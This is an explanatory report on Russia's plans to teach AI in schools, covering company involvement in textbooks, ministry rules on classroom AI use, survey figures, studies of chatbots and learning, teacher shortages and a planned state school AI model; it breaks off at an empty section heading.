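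Alongside the textbook, the ministry is developing a state digital platform where pupils can practise what they have learned. It will include material on public digital services, such as the government portal Gosuslugi. Officials haven't explained how it relates to the Alliance's platform.

### Are companies teaching children to use their own products?

To some extent they are. Sber and Yandex appear at almost every stage of the plan:

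| | Sber | Yandex |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot named in official guidance | GigaChat | YandexGPT |
| Image generator named in official guidance | Kandinsky | Shedevrum |
| Textbooks for grades 5–9 | Alliance member; one of its executives chairs the Alliance's supervisory board | Alliance member |
| State computer science textbook | no announced role | co-developer |
| Teacher retraining with the ministry | partner | partner |

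The commercial interest is clearest in a remark by Vedyakhin, who is also first deputy chairman of Sberbank's management board. He said pupils who become really interested in AI will be able to learn more and start developing their own solutions based on GigaChat. People tend to keep using the tools they learned first, so a textbook that leads interested pupils to GigaChat may win Sber customers or future employees. Vedyakhin presented the same books as an investment in the country's competitiveness and sovereignty, which is compatible with a commercial interest.

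UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, warned in its 2023 *Global Education Monitoring Report* that much of the evidence on education technology comes from those trying to sell it. In the Alliance's announcement, for example, Yandex's director of education, Daria Kozlova, said that pupils who practise regularly with the company's AI tools score over 10 points above the average on the state exam at the end of school.

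That comparison doesn't show that the tools help. Suppose the average score is 60, and hard-working pupils get 70 whether or not they use Yandex. If only hard-working pupils practise regularly with Yandex, its regular users will score 10 points above average even though the tools made no difference. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare similar pupils with and without the tools, ideally by assigning the tools at random. Even if Kozlova's figure were sound, it would be evidence about exam practice with AI, not about the textbooks.

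Nadezhda Kolesnikova, Prosveshchenie's editor-in-chief, says the publisher joined forces with the Alliance because specialists who work in the field must write AI textbooks. Sber and Yandex are among the very few Russian organisations that have built large language models. Their engineers know how these systems fail, while a schoolteacher or textbook author without that experience could easily repeat something that was out of date two years ago.

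The project also has some teaching expertise. Elena Kazakova, who speaks for the team that created the series, directs the Institute of Pedagogy at St Petersburg State University, according to her lecture slides, *Промпт для ИИ: усилить в человеке человека*.

Kolesnikova's argument is a convincing reason to have company engineers on the team, but not to let them choose the examples, the classroom tools and the evidence of success. An engineer can explain how a chatbot works without deciding which one the class uses. The ministry has experts review textbooks before it lists them, but a reviewer who checks a book against the standard may not notice that it favours one company.

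One way to judge the books' independence is to check whether they include failures by Sber's and Yandex's own systems. A good exercise would have pupils ask GigaChat and YandexGPT the same question, then use a library book to find the mistakes in both answers. The official guide by Самылкина and Салахова comes fairly close, since it has pupils use Yandex's AI search and warns that such tools often cite sources unreliably. But Самылкина and Салахова work for a university and a state institute, so it was easier for them to be critical.

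The companies' role may soon grow. *Путин предложил награждать педагогов за успехи учеников в сфере ИИ* (Балакирев, 2026) reports that, at AI Journey in November, Putin suggested that the Alliance consider giving awards to teachers whose pupils excel in AI or other advanced fields. Such awards would probably go mostly to teachers at selective schools, who already have the strongest pupils. They would also give some teachers a reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose products they are supposed to teach children to question.

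## May pupils use AI for their schoolwork?

Pupils may use AI for schoolwork from grade 5 if their teacher allows it, but not in exams or in tasks where they have to show what they know. In grades 1–4 they may use it only with a teacher's help. The ministry set out these limits in September 2026, when most Russian teenagers were already using AI.

### How many pupils already use it

The survey with the clearest details covered 600 Russian pupils aged 14 and 15, who answered online between February and April 2026. The association behind "I Am a Professional", an olympiad for university students, published the results, and Vesti.ru reported them in June. Of the pupils, 78% already used neural networks. The main use was study (71%), including essays, problems and explanations, followed by replacing a search engine (53%) and creative work and entertainment (26%).

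It's unclear whether the 71% refers to all the pupils surveyed or only to those who use AI. If it refers only to users, about 55% of all the pupils surveyed study with AI (0.71 × 0.78). An online survey may attract pupils who spend more time online, so the true figures could be somewhat lower.

Researchers at the Higher School of Economics (HSE), a Moscow university, found almost the same level of use. According to Sostav's *Нейросети стали частью школьной жизни* (2026), which relays a report in Ведомости, 79% of pupils in grades 6–11 use AI, as do 87% of those in the senior classes. About 60% use it at least once a week. Pupils mostly use it to get simple explanations of difficult topics or to find information for lessons. About 80% have come across mistakes in its answers.

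The HSE figures came without a sample size, and it is not entirely clear whom they cover. Alexander Milkus, who heads an HSE laboratory on media in education, gives the 79% as a figure for grades 6–9 in his August article *«ИИ для них — оракул»* (Аргументы и факты, 2026).

Говорит Москва's *Исследование: две трети школьников уже используют нейросети* (2026) reports that half of parents in a survey by the financial marketplace Finuslugi had noticed at least once that their child was hiding AI use for homework. Only 20% of parents disapproved of using AI for study, and 22% encouraged it. This survey also came without a sample size.

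Surveys are better for counting users than for finding out what pupils do with the answers, because a pupil who copies a chemistry answer and one who asks why it is right both count as "using AI for study". In her slides for teachers, *Взаимодействие с инструментами генеративного ИИ в школе*, HSE education researcher Irina Dvoretskaya describes pupils using AI to get ready-made homework answers, especially in subjects that matter less to them, and to meet a requirement with little effort.

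### What the ministry recommends

The ministry put its rules in a set of recommendations for teachers, which it had sent to the regions by 15 September, according to Учительская газета. Российская газета summarised them on 26 September:

| Grades | What pupils may do with AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | use it only with a teacher's help |
| 5–9 | with the teacher's permission, find and organise information, get explanations of difficult ideas, make visual material and test hypotheses |
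| 10–11 | all of the above, plus analyse data, build forecasting models and automate calculations for projects and research |

The ministry's guidelines are recommendations, so a school that wants firm rules has to write them into its own regulations. Under the guidelines, a primary teacher can put a question to a chatbot in front of the class. Some news outlets made the guidelines sound stricter than they are. Говорит Москва used the headline *Минпросвещения запретило младшеклассникам пользоваться ИИ* (2026), meaning that the ministry had banned younger pupils from using AI.

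Pupils may not present a text or project produced entirely by AI as their own work. If a seventh-grader has to write an essay about a Pushkin story, she can ask a chatbot what an old word means, with her teacher's permission, but she can't hand in an essay that the chatbot wrote. She might also use the chatbot's outline, reword two of its paragraphs and write the rest herself. The word "entirely" leaves that case open, so her teacher would have to decide.

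Teachers also can't easily tell whether a pupil used AI at home. Dvoretskaya lists some signs: a sudden improvement, none of the usual mistakes, and very even reasoning. These are reasons to ask the pupil about the essay, but they don't prove AI use, because help from a parent or private tutor could produce the same signs. Dvoretskaya's more useful advice is to change the task. For example, pupils could use AI to plan the essay and collect arguments, then write it on their own.

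Pupils may not use AI at all in state exams. The exam rules already forbid phones and other communication devices, so the ban on AI changes little in practice. The ministry recommends that pupils not use AI in ordinary school tests either.

### What teachers may and may not do

Teachers get much more freedom than pupils. They can use AI to prepare lesson notes, tests, presentations and videos, to adapt materials for children with disabilities, and to keep records. They remain responsible for the result, and have to check the facts and make sure the material suits the curriculum and the children's age. They should also label the material as made with AI and tell parents that they use AI, for instance at a parents' meeting.

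Under the data rules, teachers may not upload marks, internal documents, or personal data about pupils, parents or staff. Говорит Москва adds children's work to the list and reports that any information on outside servers must be anonymous. Teachers therefore can't give pupils' essays to a chatbot to mark.

These rules are hard to reconcile with another part of the same document, which allows teachers to use AI to analyse pupils' results and spot learning difficulties early, since that is difficult without marks. The ministry may have in mind anonymous records or state education systems. It prefers state systems and Russian AI models to other services. Data that could identify a child also needs separate consent from the parents, who must first be told about the risks.

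HSE found that ChatGPT, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and the Russian services YandexGPT and GigaChat were among the most popular with pupils. In the Finuslugi survey, Yandex's Alisa AI came first with 45%, ahead of GigaChat (36%) and ChatGPT (33%).

### The trial in Moscow region primary schools

The ministry is more cautious about younger children. On 26 November Kravtsov told journalists that the ministry had no recommendations on studying AI in primary school. He said that the Moscow region, which surrounds the capital, had an "experimental regime" in which psychologists and teachers were looking at how primary pupils could use AI under supervision. РИА Новости reported that the main principle was to do no harm to the child.

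This is compatible with the September recommendations, which cover using AI, not studying it. It is less compatible with Kravtsov's claim in October that primary pupils already encounter AI in lessons on "the surrounding world".

Kravtsov didn't say how many schools were involved, which tools the children used, how long the trial would last or what the psychologists would measure. "No harm" could therefore mean that no child became upset during a lesson, or that children who used AI could still read and do arithmetic as well as those who didn't. The ministry would need the second finding to decide whether to let younger pupils use AI, and getting it would require a comparison group and at least several months.

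### Is Kravtsov's warning right?

On 6 August Kravtsov said that independent work was still the most important condition for learning the material and passing the state exams. He told Parlamentskaya Gazeta through the ministry's press service that pupils who hand all their schoolwork to a neural network do not gain real knowledge and skills.

The best-known experiment on this question, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), supports him. In autumn 2023, Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani, Alp Sungu and colleagues worked with nearly a thousand pupils in grades 9–11 at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised it, and then they took an exam on it without any help.

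The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three kinds of practice:

- One group had only their textbooks and notes.
- Another also had an ordinary chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, which would answer whatever they asked.
- A third had a tutor version of the same model. The researchers gave it the correct solutions and the teachers' advice on common mistakes, and told it to offer hints without giving away the answer.

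The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% compared with textbooks and notes, and the tutor version raised them by 127%. But in the exam, pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Pupils who had used the tutor version did about as well as the group without AI.

To see what these percentages mean, suppose that pupils with only textbooks average 30 points out of 100 in both practice and the exam:

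| How pupils practised | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 30 | 30 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 44 | 25 |
| Tutor version | 68 | about 30 |

Many pupils asked the ordinary chatbot for the answer. They didn't realise that they had learned less than the others. A pupil who says that AI helps her with maths could therefore be wrong, and so could her teacher, if the only evidence is her homework.

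Kravtsov warned about pupils who hand over *all* their work to AI. The pupils in the experiment used it only for practice and had a teacher's explanation in every session, yet it still lowered their exam scores. The tutor version, however, did no measurable harm, so the problem was how the pupils used AI.

Russian discussions often rely on weaker evidence. *Сценарии влияния ИИ на образование* (2026), from the industry body Digital Economy, cites three foreign studies that link AI to less critical thinking or less mental effort. One is a survey of 319 knowledge workers, and another combines questionnaires and interviews with 666 people. Neither can show that AI caused the difference, since people who dislike checking facts may be more likely to rely on a chatbot. The third, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was a four-month experiment that compared people who wrote essays with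 AI, with a search engine or with no tools. The AI users did worst on several measures, including brain activity, but the study had only 54 participants, all adults.

### When AI helped

A trial in Sierra Leone had a much better result. For eight weeks, teachers there led lessons in which pupils used a tutor based on Google's Gemini model. Google DeepMind reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) that the pupils' maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, that gain would move a pupil from the middle of the group to above about 60% of it.

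Google estimates that this is more than a year of typical progress. That comparison depends on how much pupils in those schools normally learn in a year, so a Russian pupil wouldn't necessarily gain a year. Google was also reporting on its own product, although the trial was randomised.

The two experiments differ in at least three ways that could explain the results. In Sierra Leone the pupils had a tutor, while the Turkish pupils who did worse had a chatbot that gave answers on request. Teachers led the work with AI in Sierra Leone, while pupils in Turkey used it by themselves after the teacher's explanation. The technology in Sierra Leone was also newer. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and in the Turkish experiment the ordinary chatbot gave a correct answer only about half the time. Google released its first Gemini model in December 2023.

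The age of the model can't be the whole explanation, because both Turkish chatbots used GPT-4 and only one of them did harm. Today's models solve school maths problems far more reliably, so pupils would now copy fewer wrong answers. But pupils have less reason to think when a chatbot is nearly always right, so copying could do more harm now than in 2023. It would take a new experiment to find out.

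The Sierra Leone tutor also helped stronger pupils most. If the same happened in Russia, AI could widen the gap between pupils even while the average rose.

The main lesson for Russian schools is that a teacher's permission isn't enough. The ministry's recommendations cover when pupils use AI and for what, but a ninth-grader with permission can still open an ordinary chatbot and ask for the answer. The Turkish experiment suggests that the pupil would be better off with a tool that doesn't give answers.

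### An AI model built for schools

On 6 December Kravtsov told РИА Новости that the ministry was working on the president's instruction with the Ministry of Digital Development and Sber to develop a specialised AI model for schools, and planned to present it in September 2027.

Officially, the idea for an education model came from Alexei Morozov, the computer science teacher from Tver who had proposed the AI course in August. He suggested it to Putin, who backed it. On 9 October Kravtsov said the ministry had decided to create the model and was choosing a technology partner, РИА Новости reported. But Kravtsov had already announced a similar plan in October 2025, for a national AI system to support pupils and teachers by 2030, according to www1.ru. Morozov's proposal probably sped up an existing project, or gave the ministry a good occasion to announce it again.

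The date has moved twice:

| Date of statement | When the model is due |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | by 2030 |
| 11 November 2026 | by the end of the 2026/27 school year |
| 6 December 2026 | September 2027 |

The latest change delays the model by only a few months, but it means pupils won't have it before the compulsory AI course begins. "Present" may also mean a demonstration, with ordinary schools getting access later.

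Kravtsov gave the fullest description of the model on 11 November, as reported in Коммерсантъ's *Нейросеть вызовут к доске* (2026). It should assist teachers and support pupils who have fallen behind or have to study at home. The ministry will recommend it as an addition to ordinary teaching. Kravtsov also said nothing like it existed anywhere in the world. That is hard to accept unless he meant a state-controlled model, because teachers in Sierra Leone have already used an AI tutor in a trial.

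Very little is known about the safeguards. Kravtsov promised a protected network that is safe for children, based only on proven teaching methods and reliable information. He also said the ministry would test the model to rule out errors before deciding whether to introduce it.

Testing can reduce an AI model's errors but can't rule them out. Even a model built on reliable facts can combine them into a false statement. Sergei Karaev, a deputy director of Novy Vzglyad, a private school in the Moscow area, told www1.ru in 2025 that the system would have to meet educational standards, but that nobody could remove every mistake from its answers. Pupils would still have to check them.

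The ministry hasn't said whether the model will give hints instead of answers. In 2025 Kravtsov said that the planned system should help pupils but not help them cheat in tests, which suggests that officials have thought about the problem. The word "protected" doesn't make clear who can see a child's questions or how long the system keeps them. Both matter, particularly if she asks about something other than homework.

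The choice of test site could also be a problem. Kravtsov said Sirius might be a test site for the model, according to РИА Новости and Коммерсантъ. Sirius, on the Black Sea coast near Sochi, is best known for its centre for gifted children. Such pupils are good at finding mistakes in a chatbot's answers, so they could help the developers a great deal. But the model is supposed to help pupils who have fallen behind, and the ministry can only find out whether it does by testing it with them.

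## Do schools have the teachers, hours and computers?

Most schools can probably teach pupils to use AI tools with reasonable care, but only 10–20% of senior pupils are likely to study the machine-learning part of the advanced course. The biggest obstacle is a shortage of teachers. The exercises need little computing power, and the new rules on classroom equipment don't apply until 2030.

### Few vacancies, long weeks

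According to the ministry, schools had 12,000 open teaching posts at the start of 2026/27, equal to 1.1% of all teachers. It wants a share of no more than 1% by 2030 (РИА Новости, *Доля открытых вакансий в школах не должна превышать 1% к 2030 году*, 2026). In August Kravtsov said the share had fallen from 1.8% a year earlier, and in September the ministry told РИА Новости that vacancies were at a five-year low.

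A separate count by the personal finance magazine Т—Ж found nearly the same total. The magazine analysed every advertisement on the state job portal and found 11,500 openings for subject teachers unfilled in September (*Т—Ж: в школах не хватает 11,5 тысяч учителей*, 2026). Mathematics had the most (2,749), followed by Russian language and literature (1,657), physics (1,150) and foreign languages (1,105). Computer science ranked below these four, so it had at most about 1,100 openings nationally, although it came third in some regions.

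Neither count includes the number of computer science teachers already in post. There are at least 14,607, because that many answered an official survey between March and June 2024. The results are in *Аналитическая справка по результатам мониторинга реализации ФРП* (2025), on the state's curriculum portal.

The number of open posts is therefore not really in dispute. Critics object that it is the wrong measure of a shortage, and their own estimates are far higher:

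| Source | Estimated shortage of teachers |
|---|---|
| Ministry | 1.1% |
| Svetlana Demina, a lecturer at Herzen University in St Petersburg | 10–11% |
| Unnamed experts cited by the site gmd.live | 30% |

In *Актуальные проблемы кадрового потенциала сферы образования*, Demina infers the teacher shortage from falling teacher numbers and rising pupil numbers. gmd.live explains that official figures count a vacancy only when there is no teacher at all, so a village school where one person teaches mathematics, chemistry, art and physical education officially has no vacancy.

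Extra hours hide a shortage in the same way. A full post is normally 18 teaching hours a week, and Т—Ж reports that the average teacher held more than 1.5 posts in 2025/26. A school with 30 posts and 20 teachers, each holding 1.5 posts, would have no vacancies. If every teacher went back to one post, ten posts would be empty. That is a third of the total, close to the highest estimate in the table. This calculation overstates the problem, because some teachers want the extra hours for the money, but it shows how schools can have a vacancy rate of 1.1% and very tired teachers.

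The ministry's press service said in October that teacher training should follow schools' real needs and that support should continue after graduation. The ministry also wants young specialists to make up at least 40% of staff by 2030. These plans concern the future supply of teachers and do not reduce the hours of those teaching now.

Computer science teachers also work long weeks. In the 2024 survey, 57% taught at least 23 hours a week and 27% taught at least 30. The survey report describes some of them as a "staff reserve" for extracurricular courses, because most teach no more than 30 hours and about a third run no such courses. That is optimistic, since a teacher with 27 lessons a week already has one and a half times a full-time teaching load.

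The planned AI course for grades 5–11 will add to teachers' workload. Suppose those grades have 10 million pupils in classes of 25, and each class has one lesson a week. That would be 400,000 lessons a week, enough work for about 22,000 full-time posts, which is nearly twice the number of vacancies the ministry reports. Schools will probably share the lessons among existing staff, including many who don't teach computer science.

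### Pay and age

Teaching vacancies offer an average of 40,782 roubles a month (about $500), according to Т—Ж. The average wage in Russia in June 2026 was 114,743 roubles, 2.8 times as much. This comparison exaggerates the gap because teachers also receive bonuses and regional supplements. gmd.live puts their average actual pay in 2024 at 71,000 roubles, with around 144,000 in Moscow and 30,000–40,000 in Chechnya, Ingushetia and several other republics.

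Pay is a particular problem for computer science because someone who can teach a class to train a neural network can usually also find work as a programmer or data analyst. Nikolai Komlev, who heads an association of computer and IT companies, told Капранов and Агранович for *Исследование: Попасть в ИТ выпускникам школ становится все сложнее* (2026) that developing teaching staff is one of the important problems in schools. He wants regions to copy those that already do well. The ministry's October statement on vacancies, as РИА Новости reported it, didn't mention pay.

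The teaching workforce is also ageing. The share of teachers over 60 rose from 11.5% in 2017 to nearly 17%, and they outnumber teachers under 35 in 22 regions, according to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Education Crisis* (2026). Readers should treat these figures with caution because Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in describing a crisis, but Demina also writes about an ageing workforce.

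In the 2024 survey, 17% of computer science teachers had worked for 30 years or more and 19% for up to five years. The most experienced began teaching in the 1990s or earlier, long before schools had reason to cover machine learning. But more than 90% of all the teachers surveyed thought the subject should include modern technologies such as AI and big data, and only about 16% wanted to limit them to the advanced level.

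Teachers lack materials. About two-thirds of those surveyed wanted books of practical exercises, and more than half wanted collections of tests. The survey report recommended supplying both. The 2025 guide by Самылкина and Салахова only partly fills the gap, because it offers suggestions, which are less useful to a busy teacher than exercises with answers.

### What does AI training for teachers cover?

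More than 5,000 teachers in the Samara region have taken training related to the new AI course, according to Samaratoday.ru's *В школах Самарской области начались занятия по курсу «ИИ и информационная безопасность»* (2026), which links to a post by the region's governor. The article doesn't give the length or content of the training. One region is unlikely to have 5,000 computer science teachers, so most of them probably teach other subjects.

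One example of short teacher training is a pilot session in Moscow, which the city's education department, Moscow City University and Moscow State University designed for mathematics and physics teachers. It lasts about two hours (2.5 to 3 academic hours of 45 minutes). The slides, *Технологии искусственного интеллекта в школе*, start with how a neural network adjusts its weights and how a language model predicts the next piece of text. Most of the rest is about using chatbots to simplify explanations, write exercises at three levels of difficulty and give feedback on pupils' answers.

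The best part is about checking. In one example, a chatbot has to find how high a body rises if someone throws it straight up at 10 m/s, taking gravity as 10 m/s². It correctly finds that the body rises for one second, then calculates the height:

h = 10 × 1 − 10 × 1² = 0 m

The answer is absurd, since the body has been rising for a second. The chatbot left out a factor of one half, and the correct calculation is:

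h = 10 × 1 − ½ × 10 × 1² = 5 m

The trainers recommend asking a chatbot for a method or a short Python program and then checking the formulas in it. They also warn about the "verification tax", the time a teacher spends checking AI output. If checking takes longer than writing the exercise by hand, the tool isn't worth using.

The training slides show how hard it is to check AI drafts. One slide has a simplified explanation of the quadratic function y = ax² + bx + c, which the trainers present as an AI draft that a teacher has corrected. According to the explanation, the graph is like the path of a ball, the ball flies up if a is positive, and the vertex is the highest point. But when a is positive, the vertex is the lowest point, and for a ball in flight, a is always negative. If the experts who run the training can miss this, a teacher preparing six lessons for the next day can miss it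 too.

Two hours may be enough for a physics teacher who wants to use a chatbot sensibly, but it is far too little to prepare a computer science teacher to help a pupil find out why a network isn't learning, and the Moscow session isn't meant to do that. The computer science teacher needs to have cleaned data, trained several models and seen them fail, which probably takes weeks.

### One hour a week, hundreds of pupils

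Самылкина and colleagues cut several topics, such as the Hamming code, to fit the basic level into one hour a week. They also removed a phrase about mastering the "theoretical apparatus" of the subject, because pupils only need to convert between number systems and know elementary logic.

Those cuts make some room for AI tools, but teachers who see each class once a week have a lot of marking. A teacher who fills an 18-hour post with one-hour weekly lessons has 18 classes, or 450 pupils if each class has 25. If each pupil hands in one page checking a chatbot's answer, and the teacher spends four minutes on each page, the marking takes 30 hours. Mathematics had only 124 pupils per teacher last year, according to gmd.live, because it has many more lessons a week.

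Many schools split classes in half for computer lessons, which doubles the number of lessons they have to staff. Whether or not a class is split, its teacher is unlikely to read much individual work, so schools may in practice cover the requirement that pupils understand the limits of AI with a short discussion or a multiple-choice test.

The advanced level has four hours a week, so a teacher with the same post could teach four groups and get to know each pupil's project. Hours are less scarce there, although many new topics still have to share them.

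### The equipment rules start three years late

According to Амурская правда, the 2027 standard requires at least 40% of classrooms to have interactive boards or panels, printers and multifunction devices. The rules also cover digital laboratories for physics and digital microscopes for biology, and favour Russian equipment.

Schools have until 1 September 2030 to meet the equipment rules, three years after the first pupils start under the standard. The ministry's press service gave that date for the rules as a whole, according to Алиева (2026), in *В школах России начнут изучать основы нанотехнологий и работу с ИИ*, on the Zvezda television channel's site, so schools probably won't have to meet the 40% rule before then.

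The delay gives regions time to find the money, and many schools already have some of the equipment. But the first two year groups under the standard will finish school in 2029 and 2030, before the rules apply, so the ministry has promised all of them the new teaching without promising the equipment.

The 40% figure is also a poor guide to whether a school can teach machine learning. An interactive board helps a teacher demonstrate a program, but each pupil needs a working computer to write one. A school could meet the 40% rule without buying any more computers for pupils. It would be more useful to know how many pupils share a computer in computer science lessons, how old the computers are, and how fast the connection is when a whole class is online. The ministry included none of these figures when it presented the standard.

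Most school exercises need little computing power. Fitting a line to 60 days of canteen records takes a fraction of a second on an old laptop, and a small network that recognises handwritten digits can train in minutes without a graphics card. Pupils can't train a chatbot like GigaChat at school, but they aren't expected to.

Installing the foreign software libraries is mostly a practical problem, since their open licences allow a school to copy them. If PyTorch takes 200 megabytes, downloading it separately to 15 classroom computers means transferring 3 gigabytes. That takes 8 minutes at 50 megabits per second, but 80 minutes, nearly two lessons, at 5. A teacher can instead download the files once and copy them from a memory stick. The lesson can then go ahead even if a site becomes unavailable or the school's internet filter blocks it.

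Basic-level lessons depend more on an internet connection, because pupils need to be online to use YandexGPT but can train a small model offline. A school with poor internet may therefore find the basic course harder to run than the more difficult one.

### How many pupils will study machine learning?

The state exam in computer science gives a rough upper estimate. About 106,000 people took it in 2022 and 128,000 in 2025, according to a report by the industry body Digital Economy that Капранов and Агранович describe. The number rose another 6% in 2026, the exam regulator said in Российская газета's *Подведены итоги основного периода ЕГЭ-2026. Что нужно знать* (2026). That makes about 136,000, or about 21% of grade 11 pupils if roughly 650,000 finish the grade in a year.

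The number of exam entries is an imperfect measure of how many pupils take the advanced course. Some entrants take the basic course and prepare with a tutor, and others left school in earlier years. A few pupils on the advanced course skip the exam.

The 2024 survey suggests the true share is lower than 21%. Only 30% of computer science teachers said their school had advanced classes in grades 10 and 11. If all schools were the same size, 70% of the senior pupils in those schools would have to take the advanced course to reach 21% nationally, which is implausible. Schools with advanced classes are probably larger than average, and the survey badly underrepresented big cities, so it conflicts with the 21% figure less than this calculation suggests. A reasonable estimate is that 10% to 20% of senior pupils take advanced computer science.

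Only 44% of ninth-graders went on to the senior classes in 2024, according to Ukrainian intelligence figures published by the news agency UNN. If that is right, the machine-learning content will reach between 4 and 9 of every 100 children in a year group.

Parents' answers suggest that lack of demand isn't the main obstacle to advanced computer science classes. Vesti.ru's *Названы самые популярные профильные классы в российских школах* (2026) reports that 34% of more than 2,000 parents surveyed by the presidential academy RANEPA named computer science as a priority for advanced study, just behind mathematics and Russian. But in the 2024 survey, 58% of teachers said their school had no advanced classes and no plans to open any. The report on that survey recommended making such classes more popular, especially in grades 7–9.

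University admission rules now encourage some pupils to choose physics over computer science. Andrei Bogdanov, who directs a foundation that develops physics and technology schools, says that from 2026 dozens of engineering courses require the physics exam, where they previously accepted computer science instead. The number of physics candidates rose by 24% in a year, four times as fast as the number of computer science candidates.

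Although more pupils now take the computer science exam, the average score slipped from 59.3 in 2022 to 58.7 in 2026, while the average in advanced mathematics rose from 56.9 to 66.3. After the 2025 exam, the teacher-development institute in the Vladimir region, east of Moscow, issued *Рекомендации для системы образования по совершенствованию методики преподавания информатики*, which advised teachers to tell pupils that the average was falling and that a growing number were scoring below the pass mark of 40. The average has most likely fallen because weaker pupils now choose the exam too, though a shortage of good teaching would have the same effect.

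### Moscow and the villages

Moscow has what the advanced course needs. Mayor Sergei Sobyanin said in Агентство «Москва»'s *Собянин: Среди московских школьников растет интерес к ИТ-направлению* (2026) that more than 6,700 tenth-graders joined the city's specialised IT classes in 2026, over 20% more than the year before. The classes run in 196 schools, with 26 universities and three IT companies as partners. Another 23,000 pupils in grades 7–9 study IT subjects in depth in a related project, which means many tenth-graders can already program when they start.

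Advanced computer science is much harder for a village school to offer. Suppose two of its ten grade 10 pupils want to take it. They need four lessons a week, as many as a group of 25 in Moscow, and someone who can teach them. The school may have one computer science teacher, who also teaches two other subjects. It could share online lessons with neighbouring schools, but that requires a reliable internet connection and a shared timetable.

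The number of teachers is falling ten times as fast in rural areas as in cities, according to gmd.live, even though a state programme pays teachers a million roubles to move to the countryside. Komlev's advice to copy the leading regions is hard to follow in places without universities or IT companies. The mobile technoparks that Putin wants could help some schools there.

Rural pupils are also less likely to still be in school when the senior course begins. According to figures published by UNN, 34% reach grade 11, compared with 47% in cities. In villages, the AI course for grades 5–11 will matter more than the 2027 standard because it reaches children before they leave.

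Free courses outside school may help some of the others. About 60,000 pupils will start learning programming languages through a separate programme in 2027, according to Санкт-Петербургские ведомости's *В 2027 году около 60 тысяч школьников начнут учить языки программирования*. The newspaper reports that about 75% of participants go on to IT or engineering degrees. Many of them had probably planned to anyway, so such a programme is better at supporting pupils who are already interested than at attracting new ones.

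## Does teaching AI at school work, and what have other countries tried?

Pupils who have lessons about AI usually do much better on tests of AI knowledge soon afterwards. It is far less certain that they remember the material a year later or use it outside the classroom. China, India, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and England all have national plans, but most are too new to have shown results.

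Learning *about* AI is different from learning *with* it. On learning with AI, Walker, Fesler and colleagues find that it is more likely to help pupils who use it to understand new material than pupils who have it do their work.

### A large effect on a narrow kind of test

*The Effects of K‐12 Artificial Intelligence Education in Enhancing AI Literacy* (2026) is the most recent summary. It is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies into one average. A search of eight databases produced the 16 articles it uses, which contain 57 separate results. Lessons had an average effect of 0.892 on "AI literacy", roughly the knowledge and skills that people need to understand, use and judge AI.

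That figure is Hedges' g. In its simplest form, it compares a class that had the lessons with a class that didn't:

g = J × (average of taught class − average of untaught class) ÷ standard deviation

J corrects for the slight overestimation of effects in small studies. It is about 1 − 3/(4n − 9), where n is the total number of pupils.

Suppose two classes of 25 sit a test with 20 questions. The taught class averages 12.6 correct answers and the untaught class 9, and the standard deviation is 4 in both. J is 1 − 3/191 = 0.984, so:

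g = 0.984 × (12.6 − 9) ÷ 4 = 0.89

An effect of this size therefore means three or four more correct answers out of 20. If the scores follow a bell curve, it moves the middle pupil in the untaught class above about 81% of that class.

This is more than three times the 0.26 that Google DeepMind reported for its maths tutor in Sierra Leone, but the comparison is misleading. In a trial of a maths tutor, both groups of pupils have already studied maths for years. Most twelve-year-olds have never heard the phrase "supervised learning", so almost any competent teaching will produce a large effect if pupils spend five lessons on it and are then asked what it means. The result shows that children can learn this material, but not that one way of teaching it is better than another.

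The average is also quite imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.548 to 1.236, or about two to five extra questions in the example. The 57 results are weaker evidence than 57 separate experiments would be, because each article contributed between three and four results on average, presumably often from the same pupils.

The meta-analysis found no significant differences by school level, year or type of publication, and concluded that AI lessons have consistently positive effects in different contexts. That goes too far. A rough calculation shows why:

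- The confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.18 for all 16 articles.
- If the articles split evenly into three school levels, each level's average would have a standard error of about 0.30.
- The difference between two levels would then have to be about 0.84 to count as significant.

That is nearly as large as the whole effect. Lessons in primary school could be half as effective as lessons in the senior classes, and an analysis of this size would probably miss the difference. Russia plans one course for grades 5–11, but this evidence can't show whether eleven-year-olds and seventeen-year-olds benefit equally.

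### Confidence is easier to measure than skill

An earlier review, *Teaching artificial intelligence in K–12 classrooms* (2024), was similarly positive. It reported that pupils learned the basic functions of AI, applied what they knew, evaluated and created AI applications, and came to understand ethical issues. Researchers commonly measured these outcomes with surveys, questionnaires and assessments.

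Surveys often ask pupils to judge themselves. A pupil who ticks "I can explain how a neural network learns" may be able to explain it, or may only have enjoyed the lessons. Self-reports are better suited to questions such as whether pupils are interested in studying computing, but they are a poor way to find out whether pupils can spot a false answer. Pupils in the Turkish chatbot experiment, for instance, misjudged how much they had learned.

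A more direct approach is to have pupils do the task. In *Learning to Use AI for Learning* (2025), researchers tested a module that taught secondary pupils to use a chatbot responsibly for their studies. Pupils worked through realistic situations and wrote prompts, and a grader based on a language model marked the prompts. The researchers ran the module in two rounds, in 11 classrooms altogether. Pupils' prompts improved with practice, and they became more positive about using AI for learning.

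The study's findings about test questions may be more useful to Russian schools than its findings about prompts. True-or-false and open questions measured the pupils' skill better than multiple-choice questions did. This suggests that true-or-false questions would suit teachers with hundreds of pupils better than multiple-choice questions, and they are just as quick to mark.

The improvement in prompts is harder to interpret. An automatic grader gives higher scores for particular features, such as stating the goal or asking for a hint instead of an answer. Pupils may learn to include those features without getting more from the chatbot. To find out, researchers would have to give the same pupils a new topic some weeks later, let them study it with a chatbot, and test them without one.

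Few researchers seem to follow pupils for long. Zhang et al. (2026), who reviewed research on generative AI in schools, call for more longitudinal studies, which test the same people repeatedly over months or years. This matters more for AI than for most school subjects. A pupil who learns in grade 5 to spot deepfakes by their badly drawn hands has learned a method that worked for perhaps two years. Checking who published a video and whether anyone else has confirmed it is a skill she could still use in grade 11. A test at the end of the lesson might not show this difference.

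### What Russia could measure before September

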